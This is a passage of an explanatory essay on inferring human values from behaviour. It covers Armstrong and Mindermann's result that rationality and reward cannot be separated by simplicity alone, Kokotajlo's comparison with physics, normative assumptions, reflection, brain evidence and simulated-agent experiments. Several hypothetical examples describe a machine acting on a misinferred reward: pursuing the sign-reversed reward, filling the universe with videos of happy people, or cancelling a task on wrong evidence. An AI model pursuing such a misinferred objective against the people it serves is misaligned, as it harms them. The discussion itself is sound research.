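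The result depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the true decomposition of Alice is written "0" and every other decomposition takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as applying a planner to a reward function or negating either one. They call a language reasonable if these operations never add more than c bits to a description, for some c that seems small enough. Given that assumption, the proof is short. The assumption is fairly mild, since ordinary programming languages meet it, but what makes a language reasonable in general is an open question.

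### Changing both signs

A machine built to avoid these three decompositions would still face another problem. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

So if (p, R) reproduces Alice's policy, (−p, −R) reproduces it too. If R is an accurate and detailed account of what she cares about, −R is an equally detailed account of someone who hates all of it, and −p describes how that person consistently gets what they hate. The two accounts differ only by two minus signs, so they are about equally complex.

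The design of the language determines whether maximising or minimising needs extra symbols, so the version without the minus signs is not necessarily a few bits shorter. We could instead write the reward function as a list of penalties, and the planner as a search for the lowest penalty.

The sign change also gives a quick way to see how badly a machine could do. The *regret* of a policy is the value it gives up compared with the best policy available:

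Reg(π′, R) = V\*(R) − V(π′, R)

where V(π′, R) is the total reward that the machine's policy π′ can expect under R, and V\*(R) is the most that any policy can expect. Now add the machine's regret under R to its regret under −R. The two terms containing π′ cancel, which leaves the gap between the best and the worst possible results under R. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be half of that gap or more.

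For example, suppose the café is worth 1 to Alice and the donut store −1, or the reverse. A machine that always takes her to the café risks losing 2 compared with the better choice. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is 1 either way, and no policy can guarantee a smaller expected loss. Everitt and colleagues proved a bound of this kind in 2017 for machines that receive a corrupted reward signal, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to inferring values.

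They also describe the potential regret as "near-maximal", which is more than the bound guarantees. But regret can reach the maximum if a machine infers −R when R is correct, because it will then pursue the worst outcome for Alice as if it were the best.

The bound describes the worst case and doesn't imply that −R is likely. An observer who thought −R very unlikely would expect to lose little by ignoring it. But the observer could not base that opinion on Alice's policy, which is consistent with both R and −R, or on a preference for simplicity.

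### The part that remains a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann state their main result as an informal theorem with three parts. They prove that, for reasonable languages, the degenerate decompositions are among the simplest and changing both signs leaves the complexity about the same. The third part is that a decomposition people would accept as reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. They restate this as a conjecture and call their arguments for it "mostly qualitative". It would be hard to give a more formal argument without an exact definition of a reasonable decomposition, and that definition would probably solve the whole problem.

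Without the conjecture, the reasonable decomposition could still tie with the degenerate ones or beat them by a few bits. If the conjecture holds, a preference for simplicity counts against the reasonable decomposition, and the more strictly an observer applies it, the worse the result.

They first argue that a reasonable decomposition must be very detailed. It must imply how large every bias is in every situation, why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which people are more prone to it. Judging irrationality feels easy to us, as social skills do, but it is very hard to program. The degenerate decompositions imply almost nothing about bias. Alice never makes a mistake under two of them, and she makes the same mistake at every step under the third.

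However, the policy already contains all the offers that people make for chocolate and wine. The reasonable decomposition adds the judgement that part of each offer is an error. So the conjecture depends on how much information those judgements add to the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann think judgements about people's rationality and values contain a lot of information, because people make them in such different ways. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices break a standard axiom of rational choice, and found that they disagreed about which answer was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. The order of the questions in a survey can also alter what people say about their own values. A particular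 decomposition of behaviour into rationality and values would therefore also contain information about the culture and history of whoever made it.

This shows that the judgements vary, but it doesn't show that they take many bits to specify. Choosing one of a million acceptable decompositions takes only 20 bits, which is negligible next to a policy of 1,000,000 bits. For the conjecture to hold by a wide margin, there must be thousands of separate judgements that don't follow from one another or from the policy. Nobody has counted these judgements, but there may well be thousands, given how many kinds of choice people make.

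Armstrong and Mindermann's last argument is that people have looked for a simple method for thousands of years without finding one. Economists have tried to infer preferences directly from choices, and philosophers have proposed adjusting principles and particular judgements until the two agree. All such proposals have been vague or disputed. They call this record indicative but not a proof.

### Kokotajlo's comparison with physics

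The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the most detailed reply. He thinks the argument proves too much, because it would work equally well against physics.

Physicists try to explain everything that happens, E, with initial conditions C and laws L, so that L(C) = E. This has the same form as p(R) = π, and it also has degenerate solutions. In one, the initial conditions are an empty void and the law states that E then happens. In another, the initial conditions are the whole of E and the law does nothing. Both solutions are only slightly longer than the shortest program for E, because each can use that program to produce E.

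If simplicity can't exclude these, we can't trust it to answer questions about what would have happened under different conditions. Kokotajlo asks, for example, whether anyone would have launched a nuclear missile if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. To answer, we change the initial conditions and apply the same laws. But if the law is just "E happens", changing the conditions has no effect, and we would conclude that publishing the codes was safe. Kokotajlo allows that simplicity may be insufficient in physics, but he expects that this argument for its insufficiency wouldn't impress most philosophers of science, even those who agree with the conclusion. The argument about values has the same form.

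Kokotajlo then proposes a hypothesis that contradicts the conjecture. Under this hypothesis, the intended decomposition is the simplest way to generate the policy. If Alice does have values and a flawed way of pursuing them, the shortest program for her behaviour might consist of exactly those two things. The fixed routine would then have to contain both, plus a few extra instructions, so a search for the shortest decomposition would find the intended one first.

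The proofs show that the degenerate decompositions are within a few bits of the simplest, but the intended decomposition could still be the simplest. Kokotajlo also thinks that the three arguments for the conjecture do not establish it. The intended decomposition may be very complex, but it would have to be more complex than the shortest program for the policy. It contains more information than the policy, but so does any particular way of generating the policy, including the shortest. Physicists have not finished their search either, and few people take that as evidence that they are wrong to favour simplicity.

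### Does the simplest program contain the values?

Armstrong replied by comparing decompositions to compressed files. Suppose one file unpacks into a picture, and another unpacks into the same picture plus a second, complicated one. If both files are as small as possible and the second picture is at least partly independent of the first, the second file must be larger. A degenerate decomposition is like the first file, because it yields the policy and almost nothing else. The intended decomposition is like the second, because it also yields many facts about bias, such as that anchoring is a bias but paying more for better-tasting chocolate is not.

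Kokotajlo answered that this assumes its conclusion. If his hypothesis is right, the list of biases isn't independent of the policy, because the shortest program for the policy already contains the planner and the reward function, and anyone who has both can calculate the biases. Armstrong accepted that there might be a simple way to get from the policy to the biases, but he thought the claim needed support and that the failure to find such a method so far was evidence against it.

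By this point they largely agreed about the logic. If the facts about bias add 50,000 bits to the shortest program for Alice's policy, the intended decomposition takes at least about 1,050,000 bits, which makes it more complex than the degenerate ones. If the facts add almost nothing, it can be as simple as the degenerate ones or slightly simpler. Which case holds depends on how human minds work, and neither of them had direct evidence about that.

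Rohin Shah doubted the hypothesis for a different reason. He accepted that a search for the shortest program might also fail in physics, but he expected that if it succeeded, it would be because the world really runs on simple laws that stay the same whatever the initial conditions. He would be "astonished", however, if people really had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour.

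Shah also argued that if a large number N of decompositions are about as simple as the correct one, the chance that the correct one is the simplest is about 1 in N. Kokotajlo objected that being nearly as simple is not the same as being equally simple. We can add an unnecessary detail to any theory and get another theory of similar length, but a search for the shortest theory will never return the new one, because the original is shorter.

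Kokotajlo is right about twists that make a theory longer. A standard simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit, so a theory 10 bits longer than another is about a thousand times less likely. But this reply requires one theory to be the original and the other to be the twisted version. There may be no fact about which is which for (p, R) and (−p, −R), since negating both parts turns either pair into the other. Choosing a different language to write them in can also reverse a gap of a few bits between their lengths.

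### Why physics can ignore a change of sign

Armstrong made the sign change his main evidence that values differ from physics. Kokotajlo replied that we could reverse the parts of any theory so that the changes cancel, and that nobody thinks this makes simplicity useless in science. Armstrong answered that simplicity does work in other fields, so this one must be different, but he didn't say much about how.

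Another commenter came closer to explaining this by comparing the problem with physics. In physics we mostly want the prediction, E, so a strange pair of laws and conditions is good enough if it produces the right E. When we infer values, we want the reward function, R, itself, so that a machine can pursue it by better means than the person has. Physicists could swap the labels "positive" and "negative" on every electric charge without changing any prediction. Swapping R for −R also leaves the predictions about Alice unchanged, but a machine that maximises the extracted reward function will then do the opposite of what she wants.

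Kokotajlo's example of the launch codes shows that physicists want not only E but also to change C, keep L and see what follows. The commenter thought that a good predictor could handle this without separating laws from conditions. We could show it a film of somebody publishing the codes and ask what comes next. Whether or not that works in practice, swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" on electric charges throughout doesn't change the answers to questions of this kind either.

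Another commenter pointed out a further difference. A law of physics takes the state of the world at one moment to its state at the next, so the history of the world contains an enormous number of examples of the same law applied to different inputs. A law that ignored its input would soon make wrong predictions. An observer of Alice sees her planner applied only to her own reward function, and never finds out what it would do with a different one. The one-line theorem relies on the planner's response to other reward functions being unconstrained.

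So the existence of degenerate solutions isn't enough to rule out simplicity as a guide to values, since physicists face such solutions too and manage despite them. But the comparison with physics doesn't show that simplicity is a reliable guide to values.

### Counting computing time as well as length

Kokotajlo himself suspected that simplicity was insufficient, partly because the shortest program for a person's behaviour might be bizarre. He imagined another universe with simple laws, whose inhabitants simulate ours and write out his complete policy in flaming letters. The program "run that universe until the flaming letters appear, then read them" could be very short, but it would contain nothing recognisable as his planner or values.

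Such a program would also take an extremely long time to run. Kokotajlo suggested that a prior that penalises running time as well as length would suit a finite mind better, though he wasn't sure it would work. It also looks promising against one of the degenerate decompositions, the one with the greedy planner. To find the action that scores 1 under R_π, the greedy planner has to check every available action, running Alice's policy again for each one. With fifty possible actions, this takes about fifty times as long as running the policy once.

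In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that add a penalty for running time, or for its logarithm, to the length of the program. Neither penalty changes the result for the fixed routine, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. For the result to hold for the other two degenerate decompositions, they must also assume that the planner can read the program for the reward function and not just its scores. Such a planner can detect that R_π is only a wrapper around the policy, remove the wrapper, and run the policy once. They only sketch the proof.

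Taking running time into account doesn't separate (p, R) from (−p, −R), because changing a sign takes almost no time, although it might also seem to help Kokotajlo's hypothesis by excluding the flaming letters.

The appendix also considers some simpler repairs. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone doesn't help, because the fixed routine has the simplest reward function possible. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone fails too, because the greedy planner is extremely simple. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate decompositions. But an observer could then divide Alice's situations into two groups, treat her as a fixed routine in one and as greedy in the other, and get a new degenerate decomposition with the required balance of complexity.

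### What is left of the argument

The one-line theorem still holds, and so do the two propositions about simplicity if the assumption about languages is accepted. Kokotajlo didn't contest any of the three. The conjecture is still open. Armstrong and Mindermann gave reasons to believe it, but Kokotajlo showed that those reasons could be true even if the conjecture is false.

Even if it is false, simplicity can favour the intended decomposition over its rivals only by a small margin. On the figures used for Alice, the fixed routine is at most a few hundred bits longer, and (−p, −R) may be a few bits longer or shorter. Observing more of Alice's behaviour would not widen the margin, since all the decompositions already predict everything she does. In the keyboard example, by contrast, the random-noise account fell further behind with every offer. Which decomposition is simplest would therefore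 depend on details of the programming language that have nothing to do with Alice. Skalse and Abate, in their survey of earlier work, describe the result in similarly limited terms, saying that a learner that prefers jointly simple planners and reward functions will always face several degenerate solutions.

Armstrong thinks two bits of information would exclude the three degenerate decompositions. He worries more about the many others that are almost as bad, which those two bits would not exclude. He thinks an observer who supplied enough information to exclude them all would have specified the intended decomposition by hand.

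A commenter on one of his other posts thought that ordinary observations would do more than this. The commenter had used a knife to make a sandwich that morning when he could have stabbed himself, and he took this to rule out any reward function on which he wanted to be stabbed. It rules those out only if we also assume that people usually manage to avoid what they dread. On the reversed account, he wanted to stab himself but usually does the opposite of what he wants, so that account predicts the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption a normative assumption.

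Kokotajlo ended up close to the same view. His example was a man who says he cares about the poor, but gives little, gives in public, and gives to ineffective charities. We could suppose that he does care and explain each failing separately, or, much more simply, that he wants other people to think he cares. Kokotajlo was inclined to think that we do use simplicity here to infer what someone wants, though he could imagine changing his mind. He also expected that a mature science of the brain would describe behaviour using many components, none of them labelled as the planner or the reward. People would then have to argue about which components a machine should be faithful to and which it should improve on, and he thought those arguments might depend on philosophy.

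## Supplying a judgement of what counts as a mistake

If the flat-hunter is about to sign for a damp flat, a friend is more likely to ask whether she has noticed the damp than to conclude that she doesn't mind it. People make guesses like this all the time, and they are often right. Accuracy and simplicity can't justify the guess, so the friend must also be assuming something that can't be read off her behaviour, such as that most people dislike damp and easily overlook it.

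A machine would also need such premises. It might get them from explicit rules, how people ordinarily describe each other, what people conclude after more thought, or how the brain works.

### Taking regret at face value

*Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* by Armstrong defines normative assumptions as those that can distinguish between two pairs of planner and reward function that generate the same policy. One assumption he examines is that stated regret is accurate. Under this assumption, if Alice says after dinner that she shouldn't have had the donut, the café was worth more to her that evening than the donut.

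This rule excludes most of the absurd accounts of Alice. If she values nothing, she has nothing to regret. If she values being exactly as she is, eating the donut was her best choice, and if she secretly hates everything she seems to love, eating it served her values. Only one degenerate decomposition remains, in which she loses a point whatever she does, so every choice is regrettable. The observer could exclude it by also assuming that she is right when she says she is glad she went to the café.

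All these accounts predict her remark, because her policy includes what she says. The normative assumption changes what the observer infers from the remark. Armstrong's post on regret describes it as an extra update. Suppose an observer thinks the donut is equally likely to have been a mistake or what she wanted, and that she is 80% likely to express regret in either case. Hearing her express regret leaves the odds at 1 to 1. The normative assumption then multiplies the odds of a mistake by, say, 20, which raises its probability to about 95%. Building this factor into the prior would have the same effect, though one method may be much easier to compute than the other.

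Armstrong treats the assumption as part of the definition of a person's reward function, because no observation can establish it. We can only ask whether the definition gives results that we accept, and for regret his answer is "kinda". Someone who expresses regret after receiving an iPhone may be speaking privately, or to the beloved but formal relative who has just given it to them, or about another present.

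So the rule has to depend on context, and Armstrong thinks this "destroys the work of the simplicity prior". Under the plain rule, the observer can look for the simplest account in which everything Alice regretted was a mistake. If some regrets don't count, an account can explain away any inconvenient remark as politeness, and the observer needs a theory of politeness to prevent this.

### Asking the pilot about the music

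Armstrong had earlier sketched some tests that rely less on what people volunteer. In *Goal completion*, a pilot wants to dock a rocket at a space station, and the engines give too little thrust 5% of the time. The pilot accelerates when he should already be braking. He may have made a slip, or he may be overconfident and planning as if the engines never failed.

His next moves help to distinguish a slip from overconfidence. After a slip, he will try to undo the damage on the next turn. If he is overconfident, he will stick to his plan and make desperate corrections near the station. On flights where the engines happen to work perfectly, he will dock without any corrections, which suggests that he doesn't enjoy making them.

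The pilot also presses harder on the accelerator, without realising it, whenever he hears "Ride of the Valkyries". To test whether this is a real preference, the machine offers, for a small price, to tell him what music will be playing on a flight he is planning. If he wants to fly fast to Wagner, he should pay, because the information affects his plan. If he isn't interested, the habit is probably unconscious, and the machine can ask whether he approves of it. His answer may still be inaccurate. For example, he might say that he doesn't want opera to make him fly faster, when in fact only Wagner does.

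Each test relies on a premise about pilots. This pilot might want to fly fast while Wagner plays and also like being surprised by the music. Armstrong dealt with such possibilities by appealing to the simplest explanation, but he and Mindermann question that step in their paper.

### Six explanations of the same bids

His chocolate example in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* shows how easily we overlook such premises. A man bids for chocolate in an auction where his best strategy is to bid what it is worth to him. The auctioneer first mentions either 60 or 0, then offers milk chocolate, described as "sweet", or dark chocolate, described as "sour". The man bids €50 for milk chocolate after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0. For dark chocolate, he bids €40 and €20.

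The number moves his bid by €10 in either direction. This may be anchoring, or he may enjoy naming prices close to numbers he has just heard. The €10 gap between milk and dark has three possible explanations. He may value milk at €40 and dark at €30. He may value dark at €40 and milk at €30, while the pleasant word "sweet" adds €10 to his bids and the unpleasant word "sour" takes €10 off. Or he may prefer dark when nobody describes it, but the words change how much he enjoys eating the chocolate. Combining the two explanations of the number's effect with the three explanations of the gap gives six possibilities. A machine buying him an unlabelled box should choose milk under the first explanation of the gap and dark under the other two.

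We could let him choose the number. If he enjoyed matching numbers, he would choose 0, so that he could match it and still name a low price. If he was prone to anchoring and knew it, he would choose the price he already meant to bid, and if he didn't know it, he might choose at random. If he chose 40 before bidding on milk, the anchoring account would look right, because to explain his choice by what he enjoys, we would have to add another pleasure, such as naming numbers close to his real valuation when asked.

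Armstrong replies that this looks contrived only because we already assume that people want more money, are fairly efficient at getting it, and either notice the anchoring or believe the number is irrelevant. He thinks these assumptions are true, in the sense that we would want a machine to use them, but a machine can't learn them just by watching the auction. He also claims that treating the man as fully rational will always be the simpler account. That goes beyond what he and Mindermann proved.

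The same problem affects the *money pump*, the standard demonstration that someone is irrational, in which a series of trades leaves a person with the same goods and less money. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's sister site pointed out that the person might enjoy making the trades and regard the lost money as the price of the entertainment.

### How many assumptions are enough

Armstrong worried that anyone who supplied enough assumptions would have written the values in by hand. But he has also suggested that if an AI system already understood human concepts, it might be enough to tell the system to read a collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true. A commenter replied that Armstrong himself understood human concepts, and asked whether he thought this method would lead him to the right assumptions.

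He was more hopeful in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Suppose developers train a machine by rewarding it for videos of happy people. The explanation that best fits the rewards is that the developers want such videos, and a machine that acted on it might fill the universe with them. But the explanation that they want people to be happy also fits well, far better than any involving stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If the developers can rule out the first explanation, the next best may be close to what they meant. Armstrong said he strongly believed this but had not proved it. He expected developers to need more examples in practice than this optimistic picture implies.

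Another way to keep the list short is to make one general assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends *resource rationality*, the idea that people make rational use of limited time and attention. This gives many apparent biases a common explanation. A habit, for example, saves the effort of planning again. An observer who makes this assumption gives more weight to decisions that a person thought about for longer, and can dismiss the reversed Alice, who consistently gets what she hates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say this may avoid the ambiguity that a preference for simplicity leaves.

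But like the proposal to treat people as good reasoners with limited computing power, it would lead an observer to infer that damp matters little to the flat-hunter. To correct this inference, the observer has to know that a landlord's fresh paint can hide a stain, and that people don't think of damp unless they see one.

A few general constraints therefore seem enough to rule out the absurd accounts of a person, but not the plausible ones that are wrong about damp. Ruling out each of those may require a separate piece of knowledge about people. The dispute is largely about whether a machine can acquire this knowledge in bulk, and nobody has settled it by argument.

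### Describing people as people do

A friend decides that the flat-hunter has missed the damp without first working through a list of assumptions. People explain each other in terms of beliefs, wants and mistakes, which philosophers call taking the *intentional stance*. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, argues that a machine has to learn this way of describing people, and that training it to predict what they do won't be enough.

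He points out that the most accurate description of a person is in terms of atoms obeying physical laws. Nobody could use this description, since nobody can observe all the atoms, but it shows that a description can be perfectly accurate without containing any wants, values or mistakes.

The perfectly rational agent of economics has clear values but isn't much like a person. A machine that modelled people this way would observe them buying lottery tickets and driving without seatbelts, and infer that both had some intrinsic value worth preserving into the far future. We could make the model more realistic by allowing for laziness, bias and ignorance, but each allowance adds another way to explain the same behaviour, which leaves the values less certain.

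Steiner used to think that the right kind of model, trained only for accuracy, would learn human values automatically. He now leans towards thinking that no such model exists. Any model flexible enough to learn human values is also flexible enough to predict people in some other way. For example, a model might use the order of the photographs in a listing and how well the flat-hunter slept to predict which flats she will take. No part of this model need correspond to her dislike of damp, and training for accuracy would not add such a part.

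One reader asked Steiner why driving without a seatbelt was irrational. He answered that it is irrational only under a description of people that already includes a desire to stay alive, and that he knew of no more universal sense of "irrational".

He suggests training machines with a penalty for describing people in ways that people wouldn't. Engineers already use simple penalties to stop models from memorising their training data, such as penalising large numbers inside the model. Human concepts are too messy for a simple penalty, so this one would probably be so complicated that a machine would have to learn it as well. Steiner asks what would then guide that learning.

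The proposal also depends on people describing each other in similar ways. Armstrong argues in *Three anchorings* that they mostly do. Almost everyone agrees that anchoring is a bias, and nobody maintains that people really value naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. He infers that most people have similar internal models of one another. The agreement isn't perfect. The post also describes a choice between two chocolate vendors, where the influence on the buyer looks more like a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently also counts against a single human way of describing people. A machine could still learn the many judgements that people share, and text written by people is an obvious source.

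### What a person would conclude on reflection

The rule about regret puts Alice's judgement after eating the donut ahead of her judgement at the door of the shop. A more ambitious proposal uses the judgement she would make if she had as much time and information as she needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (2004) is a version of this for humanity as a whole, and some moral philosophers define the good as whatever an ideally informed observer would approve of.

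This approach doesn't need a catalogue of biases, since a mistake is whatever the person would correct. It also covers errors psychologists haven't discovered yet. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* states the underlying hypothesis that any given person's values would converge to some utility function if that person had "the appropriate time/resources for reflection".

Deciding what is "appropriate" involves several choices. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong said we could begin with a person's everyday preferences and then fit them to their *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what to prefer, or do it the other way round. He didn't know which would work better. Suppose Alice loves donuts and also wishes she were someone who ate well. If the process holds her love of donuts fixed, she may conclude that eating well on most evenings is enough. If it holds her wish fixed,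 she may give up donuts.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences change for reasons other than learning. If Alice discovers that the café fries its vegetables in lard and stops going, her new preference is better informed than her old one. But people also take up an art to appreciate it more, adopt a new way of life, or adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. Their later values aren't obviously better informed than their earlier ones. A designer would have to decide which changes are legitimate, or how much weight to give a person's past, present and future selves.

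Armstrong's example of a successful change is moral progress. He traces a fairly direct line from the claim that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the men who wrote the claim didn't intend. Most readers will agree that this was progress, but we're judging it by the values it produced. A different process of reflection might have produced people who approved of its result just as strongly.

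In practice, nobody can give Alice unlimited time, so a machine would have to predict what she would conclude if she had it. People get tired, forget things and fool themselves while reflecting, so the machine would again need a model of her errors, or a reason to leave some of them out of the prediction.

### Evidence from inside the head

Two people who behave identically might have different brains, so perhaps we can tell values from errors by looking at the brain when we can't from behaviour alone. Armstrong illustrates this in *Anchoring vs Taste* with a person who has to say what a bar of chocolate is worth. One part of the person's mind, the *modeller*, lists the relevant facts, and another part, the *assessor*, takes the list and returns a price of £1 or £3.

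In one situation, the person has seen a film in which somebody buys chocolate for a penny or for £100. In another, the chocolate bar may or may not contain nuts. Both can change the price. The modeller lists the nuts but not the film, which influences the assessor by another route. Armstrong concludes that the film produces a bias and that the liking for nuts is probably a preference.

He then imagines an agent that behaves exactly the same way, but whose modeller lists the film and leaves out the nuts. He says that for this agent the effect of the film is a preference and the effect of the nuts is an irrational bias, though he wouldn't call the agent human. If we accept that the modeller's list contains the person's reasons, we could tell which effect is a preference and which is a bias by looking inside the agent, but not from its behaviour alone.

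*Bloodhounds and Bulldogs* (2023) proposes a psychological theory with a similar division between conscious judgement and the processes that feed into it. In this theory, certain cues are usually informative, and only the preconscious part of the mind knows how informative they are. A typical bias occurs when such a cue affects our judgement even though we consciously know it is irrelevant in that case.

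But a consideration can be on a person's list even if they would reject it. Once a friend has told the flat-hunter that the previous tenant died in the flat, she is consciously thinking about the death. Her modeller would probably pass it on, and her refusal of the flat would count as a preference under Armstrong's test, even though she thinks, when calmer, that the death makes no difference.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), considers the signals from which the brain learns instead of asking which thoughts count as reasons. He uses "reward function" to mean an innate disposition to treat some stimuli as good or bad when learning, not everything a person values. Food, sex and some social contact have positive values, and injury and illness have negative ones. Ice cream, books and particular friends aren't included, because people have to learn to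 value them. Butlin calls the innate values a person's most fundamental ones, because the rest are learned from them and depend on circumstances.

He then asks whether a life that scored highly on this function would be good for the person living it. Such a life would probably include plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. It might lack knowledge and achievement, but some researchers believe the brain also rewards progress in learning, which would fill part of the gap.

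Butlin gives three reasons for pessimism. First, the brain generates its own reward signals, so on one view of where the learner ends and its environment begins, electrically stimulating the brain could produce a high-reward life. Second, it's unclear how reward relates to pleasure. If they are the same, a lifetime of pleasant simulated experiences would have very high reward, but many philosophers deny that such a life would be good. Third, the brain appears to have several systems for learning values. If these use different reward functions, as they may, a person has no single reward function. It's also possible that people have none.

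Even if a person had a single reward signal that we understood well, we might not be able to tell from it what they are trying to achieve. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states that an agent pursues from the measure that trained it to pursue them. Alice is trying to have dinner at the café, while her brain's reward signal may respond to the food and the company. A machine that maximised the signal might do so in a way she would hate.

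*Reward Function Design* includes our innate drives concerning friendship, morality and self-image in the brain's reward function, and argues that these drives respond to a rough reading of the brain's own thoughts rather than to outward behaviour. If so, the reward function covers more of what people care about than a list of foods and injuries suggests. But researchers would have to find out which thoughts it rewards, and they could not learn this directly from a record of what a person does.

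Brain science could narrow the possibilities considerably, because a proposed planner that corresponds to nothing in Alice's brain would be hard to defend as a description of how she decides. But to assess the reward function, Butlin still needed a test of what makes a life good, and he took that from philosophy.

### Whether there are values to recover

All these proposals are easier to justify if people have definite values before anyone tries to find them. Armstrong himself doubts that they do. He said in the interview that there is no "true essence of human value" to reach, only pieces of values and preferences that often contradict each other when we try to extend them.

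Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty, beauty and health. In their three-stage model of a decision, a person evaluates the options in several separate ways, weighs the evaluations against each other as far as possible, and then acts. The flat-hunter might judge a flat's light, commute and dampness separately, and decide only during the viewing how much commuting she would accept for better light. A reward function would represent this trade-off as if she had settled on it before the viewing.

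Sometimes the second stage fails. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security without political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good. A single score for each option can't represent this.

*Reference Points as Information* (Dean, Enke and colleagues, 2026) offers a related explanation of loss avoidance and *coherent arbitrariness*, in which people's valuations are consistent with each other but start from an arbitrary number. People may be unsure how much they value something but still be able to tell whether it's better or worse than a reference point. In the paper's model, this uncertainty and the information from such comparisons produce both biases. The keyboard buyer, by definition, valued the keyboard at exactly $25. A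 real student may have had no figure in mind before being asked, in which case there is no original valuation for a machine to recover.

This doesn't remove the ambiguity. If the flat-hunter takes a damp flat, she may not have evaluated the damp, may have given it little weight, or may have acted against her own conclusion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may reveal too little about the concepts behind them.

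Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their role and negotiated by everyone affected. When companies pay people to compare a language model's answers, the raters mostly judge how helpful or harmless each answer is, not which one they would like for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that training on these comparisons already teaches a standard, even if developers describe it differently. They accept fitted reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against price. But they think a general assistant should respect a person's values, leave hard choices to the person, and perhaps dissuade someone who wants to hurt others out of anger.

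Several papers extend this criticism. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that current training treats all feedback alike, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that the feedback captures a single moment, while users and the world keep changing. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) calls for a minimum set of objective requirements that no AI system may violate, with room for different values beyond them, and admits that this would rule out a great many actual human preferences.

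These proposals still need somebody to decide what counts as a mistake. An assistant that calms an angry person has to treat the anger as a poor guide to what that person wants, and whoever sets the floor has to choose which preferences fall below it. But the proposals don't always need the person's true reward function. If Alice resolves in the morning to eat well and asks for donuts in the evening, her assistant could remind her of her resolution once and then place the order. People could agree on that rule without knowing whether she really prefers the café.

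## Tests on simulated people whose values are known

Nobody can check an inference about the flat-hunter's values against the values themselves, because her own account of them may contain the same errors that the observer is trying to remove. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give this as a reason to experiment on simulated people. If they had asked volunteers about their values, they would have had to guess which biases affected the answers, and might never have found out that a guess was wrong. They also couldn't have chosen which bias a volunteer had.

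In a simulation, the experimenter writes a reward function and a planner and runs them to produce behaviour. An inference program then estimates the reward function from the behaviour alone. Since the experimenter knows the true reward function, they can measure the error in the estimate.

### Nine days to write a paper

Steinhardt and Evans imagine Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works or relaxes. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and finishing raises it by R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. The observer knows the size of that drop and has to infer R. Alice relaxes for eight days and does the work on the last one.

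A perfectly rational person would never do this. She would work on the first day to avoid the penalty if R were clearly more than 1, and would never work if it were less than 1.

Hyperbolic discounting explains the delay easily. Suppose R is 2.5 and arrives the day after she works, and she divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2, or 0.25. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3, or 0.33, so she decides to work tomorrow. The next day she gets the same answer. On the last day the only alternative is never finishing, which is worth 0, so she works.

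Steinhardt and Evans compared two observers. The first assumed that Alice was rational apart from Boltzmann noise of unknown size. After watching her relax for six days, this observer was very confident that she didn't care about the task. Under Boltzmann noise, a person with a task worth doing is at least as likely to work as to relax on any given day, so the probability of relaxing for six days in a row is at most 1 in 64. Someone who doesn't care about the task and rarely makes mistakes would almost certainly relax on all six days.

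When Alice finished on the ninth day, this observer's estimate of R jumped back to about where it had started. A low level of noise could not explain eight days of waiting followed by a day of work, so the observer inferred that all her choices were very noisy, and such choices reveal little about R.

The second observer also allowed for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength, and never became confident that Alice didn't care. For most of the nine days, more data made the first observer more confident of that wrong answer, and a machine that acted on it on day six might have cancelled the task. Steinhardt and Evans add that a longer deadline would widen the gap between the two observers.

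### Temptation, foresight and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues had already built this kind of flexibility into their model of people choosing where to eat. Each simulated person has a reward function, beliefs about the world, a level of Boltzmann noise and a strength of discounting. The person also has a type, which determines whether they discount hyperbolically and, if so, whether they foresee its effects.

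The Alice who set off for the café and ended up in the donut store is a *naive* discounter, meaning that she expects her future self to weigh the options as she does now. Evans and colleagues contrast her with Beth, a *sophisticated* discounter with similar preferences. Beth knows that she would give in at the door of the donut store, so she avoids it by taking a longer route to the café.

In the model, the value of taking action a in situation s, seen from a delay of d steps, is

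EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + k · d) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

Here U is the immediate reward, k is the strength of discounting, and E averages over what may happen next. The two types differ only in how they predict their next action a′. Alice predicts it using a delay of d + 1, as though she would still be looking at the donut from a distance. Beth predicts it using a delay of 0, the delay that will apply when she gets there.

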